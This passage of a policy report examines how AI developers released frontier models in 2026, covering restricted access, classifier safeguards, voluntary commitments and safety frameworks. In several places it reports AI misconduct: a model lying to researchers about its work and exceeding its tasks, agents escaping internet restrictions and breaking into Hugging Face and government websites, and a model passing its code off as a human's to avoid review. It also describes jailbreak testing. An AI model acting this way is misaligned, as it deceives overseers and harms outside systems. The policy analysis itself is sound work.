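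The Inkling decision rested largely on marginal risk. The *International AI Safety Report* (2025) described a high-level consensus in favour of this approach, but OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b shows that it can permit the release of a highly capable model when similar ones are already available. On a test of practical biological knowledge that could be misused, described in *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management* (2026), gpt-oss-120b scored only 1.2 percentage points below OpenAI's closed frontier model, and the best models came within five points of OpenAI's estimate for human experts. Open-weight models from DeepSeek and Moonshot did about as well as gpt-oss-120b, so its release added little risk on this measure. A fixed limit close to expert level might have ruled out all of these open-weight models.

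Most developers of open-weight models don't yet collect the evidence that such proposals require. *Open-Weight AI Models Require Proportional Evaluation Approaches* (Paskov, Rodriguez and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 37 model families released from 2025 to April 2026. Only one family met all four evaluation standards it applied, and most met none.

### Access for outside evaluators

A developer that tests its own model has a commercial interest in a good result. The EU's Code of Practice, a voluntary guide to complying with the AI Act, therefore calls for "appropriate" access for outside evaluators, but doesn't explain what that means in practice. *Expanding External Access To Frontier AI Models For Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (2026) proposes a set of access levels to fill this gap. Evaluators typically get limited access, information and time, so they can miss dangerous abilities. Giving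 them more would take up the developer's staff time and carry a small risk that an evaluator leaks trade secrets.

Evaluators who work without a developer's invitation may be breaking the terms of use when they try to make a model produce harmful text, even if their purpose is to report the fault. Experts at a 2024 workshop called for legal protections and standard evaluation practices, according to Stanford HAI.

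### Who has the last word?

The proposals differ more in the evidence they require than in who makes the decision.

| Proposal | What triggers a decision | Who decides | What evidence is needed | What happens on breach |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Review board (2022) | A researcher answers a developer's call | The developer, after advice | A short proposal with an ethics statement | The public learns that the developer rejected the advice |
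| Structured access | Someone asks to use a model | The developer | Whatever the developer requires | The user loses access |
| Publication guidance (2021) | A team plans or submits research | Researchers, laboratory heads and conferences | An account of possible harm | A conference can reject the paper |
| Deployment guidance (2023) | A developer prepares a release | The developer | Its own tests, plus outside tests for frontier models | No formal penalty |
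| Joint practices (2022) | A company offers a model | The company | Tests and a record of known weaknesses | Users can lose access, but the company faces no penalty |
| Responsible-use licence | Someone uses or passes on a model | The developer sets the terms and a court settles disputes | Proof that the user broke the terms | A lawsuit, if the developer can find the user |
| Transparency report | A developer releases a model | The developer | Answers to standard questions | Critics can point out the gaps |
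| Tiered openness (2025) | A developer wants to publish powerful weights | The developer, using shared thresholds | A safety case | Depends on whether governments enforce the thresholds |
| Three zones (2026) | A developer wants to publish frontier weights | The developer | Worst-case tests and a comparison with existing models | No formal penalty, and no recall of published weights |
| Access in stages (2026) | New evidence arrives at a stage | The developer | Internal, outside and worst-case tests | The developer can end access until it publishes the weights |

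The main weakness of most of these proposals is that the developer makes the final decision. This has some advantages, since the developer usually knows the model best and a voluntary board with a veto might not have attracted any developers. Cryptographers who sent papers to the NSA for review were similarly free to refuse its requests.

Conferences, courts and hosting platforms have some power, but a developer can publish weights without their help. Outsiders can usually do little more than advise a developer on whether to publish.

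Good advice would help, though much less than shared authority. In the earlier example, five developers each had a 10% chance of wrongly releasing a harmful model. If reviewers' advice prevented half of each developer's mistakes, the chance of at least one release would fall from 41% to 23%. A binding majority vote would reduce it to 0.9%. Advice is also least likely to sway the developer most determined to publish.

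## How are the most capable models released in 2026?

In 2026 the leading American developers began offering their most capable models first to selected organisations, mostly ones that defend computer systems. Everyone else got access later, got a more limited version, or got no access. The developers keep the weights and can end anyone's access. Each developer decides alone who gets access first and how long the others wait.

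### Claude Mythos Preview

Anthropic gave its employees wide access to an early version of Claude Mythos Preview on 24 February, after a 24-hour review to check that the model wouldn't damage the company's own systems. It had not held such a review for any earlier model. In tests, the model independently found and exploited "zero-days", flaws unknown to the software's makers, in major operating systems and web browsers.

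In early April Anthropic announced that it would not offer the model to the public. It gave its reasons in the system card, a report that developers publish on a model's abilities, tests and risks. Attackers could use the same skill that lets defenders find and repair flaws, so wide access could speed up attacks. Anthropic therefore offered the model to a small number of partners for cybersecurity use only.

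Anthropic added in a footnote that its Responsible Scaling Policy, which sets the company's rules for managing catastrophic risk, did not require this decision. The company judged catastrophic risks to be low, and thought the risk from new biological and chemical weapons would stay low even after a general release. Because Anthropic was more cautious than its policy required, outsiders couldn't look up what would reverse the decision.

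Anthropic called the partnership Project Glasswing. Anthropic's *Claude Project Glasswing* names 11 launch partners, including Apple, Google, Microsoft, the bank JPMorganChase, the security company CrowdStrike and the Linux Foundation, which supports open-source software. More than 40 other organisations that build or maintain critical software also got access. Anthropic promised up to $100 million in usage credits for the model, which otherwise cost $25 per million input tokens and $125 per million output tokens.

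On 2 June Anthropic added about 150 organisations in more than 15 countries to Project Glasswing, including suppliers of power, water and healthcare. It estimated that, for most partners, a major attack on their software could affect over 100 million people. Partners were by then finding flaws faster than anyone could check and repair them. Anthropic also said in *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026) that a public release had to wait for highly robust safeguards against misuse, which neither it nor, to its knowledge, any other developer had yet built.

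### One model in two forms

A week later, on 9 June, Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 to everyone. Axios' *Anthropic releases Mythos-level model for general use* (2026) pointed out that the company was selling a public version less than three months after finding all existing safeguards insufficient.

Fable 5 has the same weights as Claude Mythos 5, which Anthropic launched on the same day for Glasswing partners. The difference is Fable's classifiers, which are separate AI systems that check users' requests. If a classifier detects a request about cybersecurity, biology or chemistry, or an attempt at distillation, the older Claude Opus 4.8 answers instead, and the user is told. The API by default blocks the request and returns a reason. Glasswing partners use Mythos 5 without the cybersecurity classifiers. Anthropic also planned a programme for biologists, with the biology and chemistry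 classifiers removed and the cybersecurity ones left on.

Anthropic reported that the classifiers intervened in fewer than 5% of sessions on average, but the rate could be very different for individual users. Most questions about biology and chemistry went to the older model, so a biologist may hardly have used Fable at all. Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2* reports that the company later changed the biology safeguards to block far fewer harmless requests.

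In one outside test, Fable 5 complied with none of the harmful single requests about cyberattacks, even when testers used 30 publicly known tricks for evading safeguards. Anthropic also offered outsiders rewards for finding a universal jailbreak, a method that defeats the safeguards on almost any request, but they found none in over 1,000 hours of testing. But the UK's AI Security Institute made progress towards one in a brief first attempt. The institute's result is more worrying, because an attacker with time and money can keep trying.

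On 2 June, Anthropic wrote that safeguards needed to be both strong and precise. On 9 June, it launched Fable with safeguards that it considered strong but admitted were imprecise. In the system card for the two models, Anthropic explains that it prioritized broad coverage to launch sooner. This is a reasonable compromise, and it means the two statements conflict less than they seem to. But the 2 June post gave no measurable test for the safeguards, so outsiders could not have known that a public release was days away.

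A US export-control order took both models offline later in June, and Anthropic has since restored them. The current versions, Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2, date from November. Anyone can buy Fable 5.2. Anthropic sells Mythos 5.2 only to vetted security teams and life scientists, at less than a third of Mythos Preview's price.

Anthropic's *Claude Mythos 5.2* reports that the restricted Mythos 5.1 scored 61.7% on one test of cyberattack skills. Claude Opus 5.5, which Anthropic sells to the public with safeguards, scored 67.6% without them. The public already has access to a model with stronger hacking skills than one that Anthropic restricted, and Anthropic now depends on classifiers to keep people from using those skills.

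### OpenAI and Google

In the same month as Mythos Preview, on 16 April, OpenAI released GPT-Rosalind, a model for biology and drug research, only to selected customers, including Amgen, Moderna, Thermo Fisher Scientific and the Allen Institute. Axios' *OpenAI launches new AI model for life sciences research* (2026) reported that OpenAI wanted customers with strong security that do legitimate research to improve health. Scientists had warned that people could misuse such models to design dangerous pathogens. Customers still need OpenAI's approval, and OpenAI's *GPT-Rosalind for life sciences research* says that buying a subscription isn't enough. OpenAI also limited GPT-5.4-Cyber, a cybersecurity model, to vetted users, according to Blockport's *Anthropic, OpenAI Limit Access After Models Find Exploits*.

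In September OpenAI moved much faster with GPT-6 Astra, a general-purpose model. Android Authority's *OpenAI launches GPT-6 Astra* (2026) noted that it was the company's first model to reach the "Critical" level for cybersecurity on OpenAI's own scale. Customers in Daybreak, OpenAI's cybersecurity programme, got it first, and Constellation Research's *OpenAI launches GPT-6 Astra* (2026) listed paying ChatGPT users next.

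OpenAI then cancelled the successor, GPT-6.1 Astra, planned for October. *OpenAI cancels GPT-6.1 Astra because it lied, cheated, and accessed apps* (Gangwar, 2026) cites a Wall Street Journal report that the model had tried to deceive researchers and gone beyond its assigned tasks. Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, told the newspaper that the model sometimes misled users about what it had done. The model also carried on without asking, even when using outside tools could be risky. OpenAI confirmed the cancellation and gave no new launch date, according to Mediafax's *OpenAI abandonează GPT-6.1 Astra înainte de lansare*, a Romanian report based on Reuters. The company hoped to reuse the underlying model for later GPT-6 models.

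Vetting customers would not have solved this problem, because restricted release protects against bad users and the fault here was in the model. A well-intentioned bank or hospital could still have received false reports from GPT-6.1 Astra about the model's own work.

Google launched Gemini 4 Argon on 30 September for members of its Fairwind Program, which gives early access to what Google DeepMind's *Fairwind Program* calls high-priority defenders, such as governments, healthcare providers and telecommunications companies. Business Today's *Gemini 4 Argon is built for longer work tasks* reported at the time that Google had set no date for a public release. Google opened the model to developers, businesses, scientists and consumers on 13 October (Kavukcuoglu, 2026, *Gemini 4 Argon*). It also released its next model, Gemini 4 Carbon, to selected security experts first, in late October, and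 *Gemini 4 Carbon is now available* (Kavukcuoglu, 2026) announced the wider release on 10 November. That release was at first limited to people who paid for Google's API or its most expensive subscription, according to Hindustan Times' *Google Gemini 4 Carbon is now available, but only for top-tier subscribers*.

| Model | First users outside the company | Wait before wider release | Position in December 2026 |
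|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos Preview | About 50 organisations, in April | About nine weeks, until a similar model came out with safeguards | Vetted users get Mythos 5.2 and the public gets Fable 5.2 |
| GPT-Rosalind | Selected companies and institutes, in April | No general release | Approved organisations only |
| GPT-6 Astra | Daybreak customers, in September | Short | On general sale |
| GPT-6.1 Astra | None | Cancelled | Never launched |
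| Gemini 4 Argon | Fairwind members, in September | 13 days | On general sale |
| Gemini 4 Carbon | Selected security experts, in October | About two weeks | On sale to paying customers |

### Who gets in

Anthropic chose the first Glasswing partners itself. Since October, security workers have been able to apply for one of three levels of access, which Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program* describes.

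| Level | Permitted work | Who can apply | Target for a decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Defense Access | Analysing malware, responding to attacks, confirming flaws | Organisations and individuals | Two days |
| Red Team Access | Authorised attacks on systems to test them | Organisations, up to 75 users | Two weeks, currently longer |
| Specialized Access | Authorised attacks on critical systems such as power grids | Organisations, up to 25 users | None |

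For example, a small company that tests its clients' security applies for Red Team Access through an online portal and proves its identity. If it has no recognised accreditation, it must have been registered for at least a year, employ at least two testers with certificates in offensive security, and supply a recent client reference or an edited test report. It must also confirm that it runs background checks and controls its staff's devices. Approval covers only work on the company's own systems, so it needs a second approval to use the model for clients. A tester who works alone, however skilled, can't get any level of access above Defense Access.

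Anthropic decides on these applications, and the US government helps review those for Specialized Access. Under an October version of the rules, Anthropic considers whether a government could force an organisation to hand over its access, and takes more care with organisations that mainly serve the military, intelligence agencies or the police. Glasswing members move to the highest level without a new review, at least for current models.

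Applicants who fail can reapply after seven days. Anthropic describes no separate appeal, and it can withdraw access "at any time in our sole discretion" if it sees a breach of its policies. OpenAI's process for GPT-Rosalind is similar. According to OpenAI's *Request access*, its staff review each request, and organisations it turns down may be eligible later.

In the early 1980s, cryptographers who disagreed with the National Security Agency could take their case to a committee of five. The review board that Liang and colleagues proposed in 2022 would have let the public see when a developer rejected its advice. A security firm that Anthropic or OpenAI refuses access has neither protection, and it may be competing for clients with a firm that was given access. An outside appeal would take little work, since the reviewers would need to see only the applicant's papers, not the model.

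### Reasons other than safety

Developers had at least three other reasons to limit access. The first is limited computing power. In June Anthropic included Fable 5 in its subscriptions for only two weeks, and planned to charge extra after that until it had enough capacity. Mythos Preview was more than twice as expensive to use, so Anthropic might have struggled to serve the public in April even if it had wanted to. But scarcity can't explain why Mythos 5 stayed restricted in June. Fable 5 has the same weights and presumably takes about as much computing power to run, and Anthropic sold it to everyone.

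Having fewer users also makes a model harder to copy through distillation. Fable's safeguards also limit help with building frontier language models. Anthropic says it fears speeding up developers who lack adequate safeguards. That fear may be sincere, but Anthropic's terms of service already forbade customers from using Claude to build competing models, and the classifier enforces that ban. A purely commercial company would be more likely to add this safeguard than any of Fable's others.

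Publicity is harder to assess. *Behold Mythos!*, an article from the education company DeepLearning.AI, describes "months of headlines" about the model before the June launch, and notes that sceptics saw the emphasis on safety as an effort to persuade the market. OpenAI faced the same suspicion over GPT-2, but the evidence of danger is much better this time. Glasswing partners found thousands of serious flaws in real software, whereas the harms OpenAI feared from GPT-2 never appeared. Some of those partners, including Google and Microsoft, compete with Anthropic and had little reason to flatter it, although they also sell access to Claude through their cloud services.

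Anthropic probably gained from the attention, and it may have been short of chips in April, but neither makes the danger less real. The safety explanation best fits the paired release in June, because Anthropic lifted the restriction on everything except the abilities it had called dangerous.

### What outsiders lose

Researchers could test Mythos Preview only if Anthropic invited them. Anthropic gave the model to outside testers, including government bodies, but most users were partners whose terms limited them to cybersecurity. More checks would have helped. Anthropic reported that, late in its evaluation, it found oversights that had put it at risk of underestimating the model's abilities and relying too heavily on its monitoring of the model's reasoning.

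The paired release solves only part of this problem. Anyone can now test Fable, but the results describe the model and its classifiers together. Outsiders have to rely on the developer to learn what the model could do without the classifiers. Comparisons between companies are weaker still. Anthropic's table for Mythos 5.2 includes OpenAI's GPT-6 Cyber score on a cyberattack test, but according to a note, each company used its own set of tasks.

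Smaller defenders also have to wait. Ten of Glasswing's 11 named launch partners were large companies, and the other was a non-profit, the Linux Foundation. By June about 200 organisations had access or an invitation, while Anthropic thought that hundreds of thousands would probably need such tools. A partner could protect its own products months before a small competitor could, and then advertise them as more secure.

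There is a good case for starting with large firms, because a repair by Apple or Microsoft protects everyone who uses their software. A small hospital gains more from that than from having its own copy of the tools. This approach is weaker for software that volunteers maintain, which large companies also depend on. In April, Anthropic set aside $4 million for donations to open-source security groups, far less than the $100 million in credits. In August it added $35 million in credits for open-source work, announced in *Bringing the cybersecurity capabilities of Claude Mythos 5 to more defenders*. Open-source maintainers can now apply for Defense Access as individuals. The gap between them and the largest companies has narrowed, but only after those companies had had the model for six months.

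### Models that stay inside the company

A developer usually has a stronger model than the one it sells, if only because testing takes time. Anthropic's staff used Mythos Preview for about six weeks before the company announced it. OpenAI never released GPT-6.1 Astra to the public. In September it also paused training on its most powerful models, according to Digital Trends' *OpenAI cancels its next AI model because it couldn’t be trusted*. An agent, a model that carries out tasks by itself, had found a gap in its internet restrictions and sent questions to a public chatbot.

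That did no reported harm, but an earlier incident did. In July 2026, hundreds of agents that OpenAI was running internally during a cybersecurity test broke into Hugging Face, which had not agreed to be a target. The Australian government and the United Nations later found that OpenAI's agents had used similar but less extensive methods on their websites.

Vetting customers could not have prevented this case, because no customer misused a model. Restricted access stops outsiders from giving a model harmful instructions, but it doesn't prevent a model from exceeding its instructions on the developer's own computers, where staff may be testing the skills that make it dangerous. Useful precautions there include cutting the test systems off from the internet and monitoring the agents.

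Withholding a model could even make this risk harder to see. Customers who use a model for thousands of ordinary tasks will notice some of its bad behavior and have no reason to hide it. If a company uses the model only internally, the same behavior may appear only in its own records. Anthropic chose to publish several such examples for Mythos 5, including one in which the model tried to pass off its code as a human's to avoid a second review. Outsiders can't tell what other companies have seen and not published.

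Releasing the models sooner would have added the risk of misuse without removing the risk of another escape, so none of this means that OpenAI should have done so. But a company that announces it is holding back a dangerous model has told the public about the risk of misuse and not about the risk of escape.

### Have rivals settled on a norm?

By November, Hindustan Times was describing a sustained period of testing before release as the norm for frontier models. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google now agree in practice on how to release a model with strong hacking skills. They keep the weights private, monitor use, and give access first to people who defend important systems.

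The companies don't agree on how long the head start should last. If, as in the earlier example, defenders with early access can repair half of the remaining flaws every four weeks, Google's 13 days with Argon would be enough to repair a little over a quarter of them, and Anthropic's nine weeks nearly four-fifths. Google partly makes up for the shorter head start by including many defenders. Hindustan Times' *Two weeks, a new AI frontier* put the Fairwind Program at 650 partners. The companies also respond differently to the same kind of danger. Anthropic kept Mythos Preview from the public although its policy didn't require it to, while OpenAI put a model that had reached its own "Critical" level on general sale.

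Similar conduct can also have causes other than a shared standard. All three companies sell to security firms and governments, benefit when expert customers find faults before the public does, and want to avoid blame for a major attack. They might have arrived at the same pattern without ever thinking about norms. Better evidence of a shared standard would be a company keeping a model restricted while a rival sold an equally capable one without limits. The paired release has made that situation less likely, because a developer can now sell its best model to almost everyone and lose only the customers whose work its safeguards block.

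The pattern is therefore better described as a common practice among three companies than as a norm, and other developers have no obligation to follow it. On 2 June Anthropic predicted that many other companies would have models as capable as Mythos Preview within six to twelve months, and that they could release them without safeguards. The six-month mark has just passed. Z.AI's delay with GLM-5.3 suggests that developers of open-weight models may also give defenders a head start, but without the control that Anthropic, OpenAI and Google keep over their models afterwards.

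## Do voluntary commitments hold when developers compete?

Anthropic, OpenAI and Google can change how they restrict a model whenever they like, but all three have made public promises about how they will test, protect and withhold their models. Governments arranged three rounds of such promises, in 2023, 2024 and 2026. Companies also publish safety frameworks, which are policies that link a model's dangerous abilities to the safeguards it needs. So far they have mostly kept the promises that required little of them and were easy to check, while Anthropic and OpenAI have made some of the most demanding ones depend on what their rivals do.

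### The White House commitments of 2023

Seven companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta, agreed to eight commitments with the White House in July 2023. Eight more signed in September, and Apple signed the following July. The companies promised to test models before release with help from independent experts, share information about risks, and protect unreleased weights from hackers and disloyal staff. They also promised to help outsiders report flaws, develop ways to label AI-made content, publish each model's abilities and limits, study harm to society, and use AI on problems such as cancer. According to the White House, the companies agreed that weights should be released "only when intended and when security risks are considered". This wording allowed deliberate releases, so Meta, which had just published Llama 2, could agree to it without changing its plans.

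The July promises about particular models covered only those "overall more powerful than the current industry frontier", a limit quoted in Digital Watch's *Voluntary commitments from leading artificial intelligence companies to manage the risks*. CNAS (2023) pointed out that this excluded any system no more capable than GPT-4. If "current" means the day of release, the limit also favours followers. Suppose one company releases a model well above GPT-4 and a rival matches it a month later. The pledge would require the leader to test its model but would not cover the rival's, although the two are equally dangerous.

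The companies that joined in September accepted a different limit, under which their promises covered models more powerful than "the current most advanced model produced by the company making the commitment". This limit brought in companies far behind the leaders but still excluded any model weaker than its maker's best.

In *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025) split the eight commitments into 30 yes-or-no indicators. They then checked whether each of the 16 companies had published evidence by the end of 2024 that it met each indicator. Two researchers scored all 480 cases separately, agreed on 75.6% of them, and settled the rest with their colleagues. The average score was 53%. OpenAI came first with 83%, followed by Anthropic with 80% and Google with 77%. Apple, which had signed only five months before the cut-off, came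 last with 13%.

All 16 companies reported what their models could do, as they would have done anyway to sell them. Eleven scored zero on protecting their model weights, and eight scored zero on rewarding outsiders who report flaws. The average score for labelling AI-made content was 92%, but half of the companies made no audio or image models and so had little to label.

A zero in this study means that the researchers found no public evidence, so a company that scored zero may still have kept its promise. Companies had promised to publish only some of this information, and they have good reason to keep security details secret. The scores also can't show whether the pledge changed anything. The July signatories averaged 69% and the September signatories 45%, although both groups had more than 15 months to comply. Wang and colleagues suspect that the July group already worked in ways that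 fit the commitments.

### The Seoul commitments of 2024

At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, 16 companies made a stronger promise, and four more joined later. Each agreed to publish a safety framework by the next summit, in France in February 2025, and to set thresholds at which a model's risks would become intolerable. If a company couldn't keep the risks below its thresholds, it promised "not to develop or deploy a model or system at all". *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (AGORA, 2024) also covers models that only match the most advanced ones, which closes the gap that favoured followers in 2023. But each company sets its own thresholds and may change its approach if it publicly explains why.

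The Midas Project, a watchdog group, found at the deadline that most of the original 16 signatories had not done everything they promised, according to Journal of Cyber Policy's *New Report from The Midas Project Finds AI Companies Fell Short* (2025). *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China* (2025) reports that by November 2025, eight of the 20 signatories still had no framework, including all three Chinese signatories: Zhipu (now Z.AI), MiniMax and 01.AI. An earlier list, METR's *Frontier AI Safety Policies*, also names the French company Mistral.

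Still, twelve companies had published a framework, and only Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind had one before the summit. Several of the others published theirs within days of the deadline. This is fairly good evidence that the pledge affected at least whether companies published a framework.

Failure to publish a document is also the easiest breach to spot. Google opened Gemini 2.5 Pro to the public in late March 2025 but published no model card, its equivalent of a system card, until mid-April, explaining that the first version was experimental. OpenAI launched GPT-4.1 that April without a system card, saying that it was not a frontier model. xAI launched Grok 4 in July and published its model card only in August. All three companies had promised in Seoul to report publicly on their models' abilities and limits. Google's and OpenAI's explanations may comply with the wording of the pledges,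 because each company decides what counts as a finished release or a frontier model.

### How a safety framework works

A safety framework consists mainly of if-then rules. The developer names an ability that could cause severe harm, decides what evidence would show that a model has it, and lists the safeguards the model would then need. If the developer can't provide those safeguards, it should stop.

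OpenAI's *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025) sets two capability thresholds for biology and chemistry, cybersecurity, and AI that improves itself. A model with "High" capability could make existing routes to severe harm easier, and OpenAI must have safeguards before releasing it. A model with "Critical" capability could open new routes to severe harm, so it also needs safeguards during development. A group of OpenAI's safety leaders judges whether the safeguards are good enough, but top management makes the final decision.

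OpenAI first had to apply these rules to Astra in August 2026, when its early tests could not rule out that the model had reached the Critical level for cybersecurity. According to Help Net Security's *OpenAI locks down Astra over potential critical cyber capabilities* (2026), the company paused any work on Astra that didn't meet its stricter security rules, such as isolated test environments and better protection of the weights. Mint's *OpenAI pauses some work on new AI model over cybersecurity concerns* described this as one of the first times a developer had publicly held back a model's development for security reasons. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* confirmed on 1 September that the model was Critical. The company began selling GPT-6 Astra the same month, which its rules allow if the safeguards are sufficient.

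OpenAI slowed down because of a rule it had written in advance, which is how a framework is supposed to work. But another OpenAI model had broken into Hugging Face only weeks before, so it is hard to know what the company would have done without that embarrassment. Free Press Journal's *OpenAI To Rewrite Preparedness Framework, Pauses Frontier RL Training* reports that OpenAI said the breach was not the only reason it tightened its standards. The company also said it was rewriting the framework because its models were reaching thresholds that mostly dated from 2023. That may be sensible, but a developer that rewrites its thresholds just as it reaches them could also loosen them.

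Most frameworks contain few rules as definite as the one OpenAI applied to Astra. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) scored all twelve against 65 weighted criteria, based on how industries such as aviation and nuclear power manage risk. Anthropic scored highest at 34%, Cohere scored lowest at 8%, and the median was 18%. A company that adopted the best existing practice on every criterion would score 54%. No company reached 25% on defining how much risk it would accept, because most relied on words such as "severe" without saying how to measure them.

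These scores measure what companies wrote, so a careful company scores badly if its document is vague. Matching the nuclear power industry is also a lot to ask of a young industry. The 54% figure is more informative because each commitment it is based on had already been accepted by at least one competitor.

### Promises that depend on rivals

OpenAI's 2025 framework allows the company to "adjust" its requirements if another frontier developer "releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards". OpenAI would first have to confirm that the risks had changed, announce the adjustment, and judge that it did not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm. It would also have to keep its safeguards "at a level more protective", presumably than the other developer's. Fortune (2025) reported that critics singled out this clause. OpenAI does not appear to have announced any adjustment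 under it.

In its February 2025 framework, Google DeepMind similarly warned that it might follow its own rules only if other developers adopted comparable ones. Anthropic's policy had an exit clause from the start, and the company has widened it twice. Williams and Freund trace the changes in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, written for GovAI, a research organisation. The table compares these changes with OpenAI's clause.

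| Policy | What has to happen | What the company may then do |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, 2023 | An "extreme emergency", such as a reckless developer close to causing a global catastrophe | Loosen its restrictions |
| Anthropic, 2024 | A rival passes a danger threshold, or is about to, without equivalent safeguards | Lower its own safeguards, while urging the US government to regulate |
| OpenAI, 2025 | A rival releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards | Adjust its requirements, after the checks described above |
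| Anthropic, 2026 | Nothing, for the strictest safeguards | Go ahead without them, unless it has a clear lead or its rivals are equally careful |

Anthropic made the largest change in February 2026. It had described its policy as "a public commitment not to train or deploy models capable of causing catastrophic harm" without safeguards that kept the risk acceptable. Williams and Freund explain that the new version drops this language, and with it the implied promise to pause. Anthropic kept the safeguards it already had but turned some stricter ones, such as protecting weights against government hackers, into recommendations for the whole industry. Under the old policy, it started from strict safeguards and could lower them if rivals were lax, whereas it now starts from weaker safeguards and promises to strengthen them only under certain conditions.

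Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) sets out when the company will delay a "highly capable" model, roughly one that could replace or greatly speed up a top research team. If Anthropic has clear evidence that no competitor will soon have such a model, it will delay its own until it can make a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained. If it has strong evidence that every competitor with such a model can make that argument, it will match or exceed their safeguards, and delay if it has to. It will also make a significant effort to copy any better safeguard that a rival uses at a similar cost, but it won't necessarily delay a model to do so.

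The promise to match careful rivals may be hard to trigger because it requires evidence about all of them. If five such rivals each had an independent 80% chance of providing strong evidence, all five would do so only about a third of the time. Anthropic admits that it will often lack the information to know whether a condition applies. Trade secrecy therefore weakens this promise even if every company is careful.

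Anthropic defends the change as a response to a collective action problem like the one in models of an AI race, where careful companies lose ground. It argues that if one developer stopped while others carried on with weak safeguards, the careless ones would set the pace and the careful one could no longer do useful safety research. Semafor reported that an Anthropic executive told Time magazine it made no sense to "make unilateral commitments … if competitors are blazing ahead". Anthropic gave up the promise in anticipation of this situation, which it acknowledges in the policy had not yet arisen.

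Williams and Freund add that the old policy could discourage honesty. If a model had reached a threshold, Anthropic would have had to adopt very costly safeguards or pause, so it had a reason to decide that none had. The new policy requires regular risk reports in which Anthropic explains why it chose to proceed. These reports also cover internal models that pose significant extra risks. Williams and Freund had already doubted that Anthropic would ever pause. They disliked the change at first but came to prefer openly stated limits over promises that Anthropic would not keep.

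They also worry that Anthropic is now more likely to release a model whose risks it considers unacceptable. A pause would alarm the public and the government, while a report that admits a high risk and then justifies the release may attract little attention. Other companies modelled their frameworks on Anthropic's and may weaken them too. Mowshowitz reports in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that many close observers think Anthropic broke its commitments, and he asks why anyone else should make a promise that Anthropic can't.

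Stelling and colleagues warn that standards could fall across the industry if companies measure their risk against each other's. Suppose two developers have safeguards rated 8 out of 10, and a third releases a dangerous model with safeguards rated 3. Under a clause like OpenAI's, the first two could each drop to 4 and still be more protective than the third, so the least careful company would largely set the standard for all of them. OpenAI's condition about overall risk should limit the decline, though its baseline can move, as in any test of marginal risk.

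Companies also revise their promises for reasons unrelated to rivals. In October 2024 Anthropic disclosed that it had finished one round of tests three days late, and that some tests had lacked basic techniques for bringing out a model's abilities. It said the risk was minimal and extended the permitted interval between rounds from three months to six, to avoid rushed work. In May 2025, eight days before launching its first model under stricter security rules, it narrowed those rules so that they no longer covered theft by sophisticated insiders. Anthropic argued that the dangers in question came from many people using an unguarded model, not from an employee stealing one. Each explanation is plausible, but both changes made the policy easier to follow.

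### The White House Accord of 2026

In September 2026 the US government asked for promises again, after models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta had got into outside systems during tests. Executives of those three companies, Google, xAI and Nvidia signed the one-page White House Accord on Super Intelligence on 29 September. "Super intelligence" is the administration's name for AI. The accord calls for four layers of control, which Infosecurity Magazine describes:

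1. The company monitors its models' abilities and behaviour during training and use, and makes sure that they don't break into other systems.
2. An internal team checks that these controls work and that staff fix any problems.
3. An independent external auditor assesses the controls.
4. An independent committee of the company's board receives the reports and makes sure that problems get fixed.

President Trump called the accord "morally binding". NDTV Profit (2026) pointed out that it has no penalties and does not specify who will choose the auditors or what standards they will apply. None of the four layers specifies when a company should withhold a model. Basu (2026) reports in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* that Amodei signed the accord but told reporters it was only "a start".

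CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026) lists dates the White House announced on 3 December. The companies agreed to form the internal team and hire the external auditor by 31 December 2026. They are to have minimum standards for their internal controls by 31 January 2027, and will "aim to" have the board committee meet by then. An auditor could therefore start work a month before the companies have agreed minimum standards to check.

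The accord is better than the 2023 commitments in one important way, because someone outside the company will examine its controls. But the company may be able to choose and pay that person, and it has not promised to publish the findings. The first deadline is still weeks away, so there is no record of compliance yet.

### Developers who have not signed

Microsoft's chief executive and Amazon's founder attended the White House meeting but did not sign, according to Hindustan Times' *Multiple AI CEOs met Trump. Only 6 signed his ‘super intelligence’ accord*. Both companies had joined the pledges of 2023 and 2024. No Chinese developer signed the accord, and DeepSeek, Alibaba and Moonshot, which make some of the best open-weight models, did not sign in Seoul either. DeepSeek and other Chinese companies have made China's own AI Safety Commitments, which resemble the Seoul ones, and METR's list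 points to an article on them.

Whether a developer signed the Seoul commitments is a poor guide to how it behaves. Z.AI signed and had no framework 18 months later. Yet in August 2026 it delayed releasing GLM-5.3's weights on safety grounds, and in November it helped write detailed criteria for publishing weights. Mistral also signed, and it continued to publish weights.

Developers who haven't signed the pledges limit what the signatories can achieve, and how much they limit it depends on how far behind they are. The UK's AI Security Institute estimated in mid-2026 that leading Chinese open-weight models lagged by four to seven months, while Raschka's count in December had the closest one about three months behind.

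Once anyone can download a model with a dangerous skill, a closed developer protects few people by still withholding it. Holding back therefore gains about as much time as open-weight models lag behind closed ones. Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview in April 2026, so a lag of four to seven months would mean an open-weight equivalent between August and November. Z.AI's announcement of GLM-5.3 in August fits that estimate, although GLM-5.3 may not have matched Mythos Preview.

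A three-month lag is still long enough to repair most software flaws at the rate assumed earlier, and Google's 13-day head start for defenders took up only a seventh of that time. A lag of a few months is far too short for dangers that take years to prepare for, such as new biological weapons, even if the signatories strictly keep their commitments.

The limit is only approximate. Researchers measure the lag with general tests, and it may be longer or shorter for a particular dangerous skill. They also count from the day a closed model's results become public, so the measured lag leaves out any time the developer kept the model entirely secret. Restricting a model may also lengthen the lag, because other developers can't easily distil a model they can't use.

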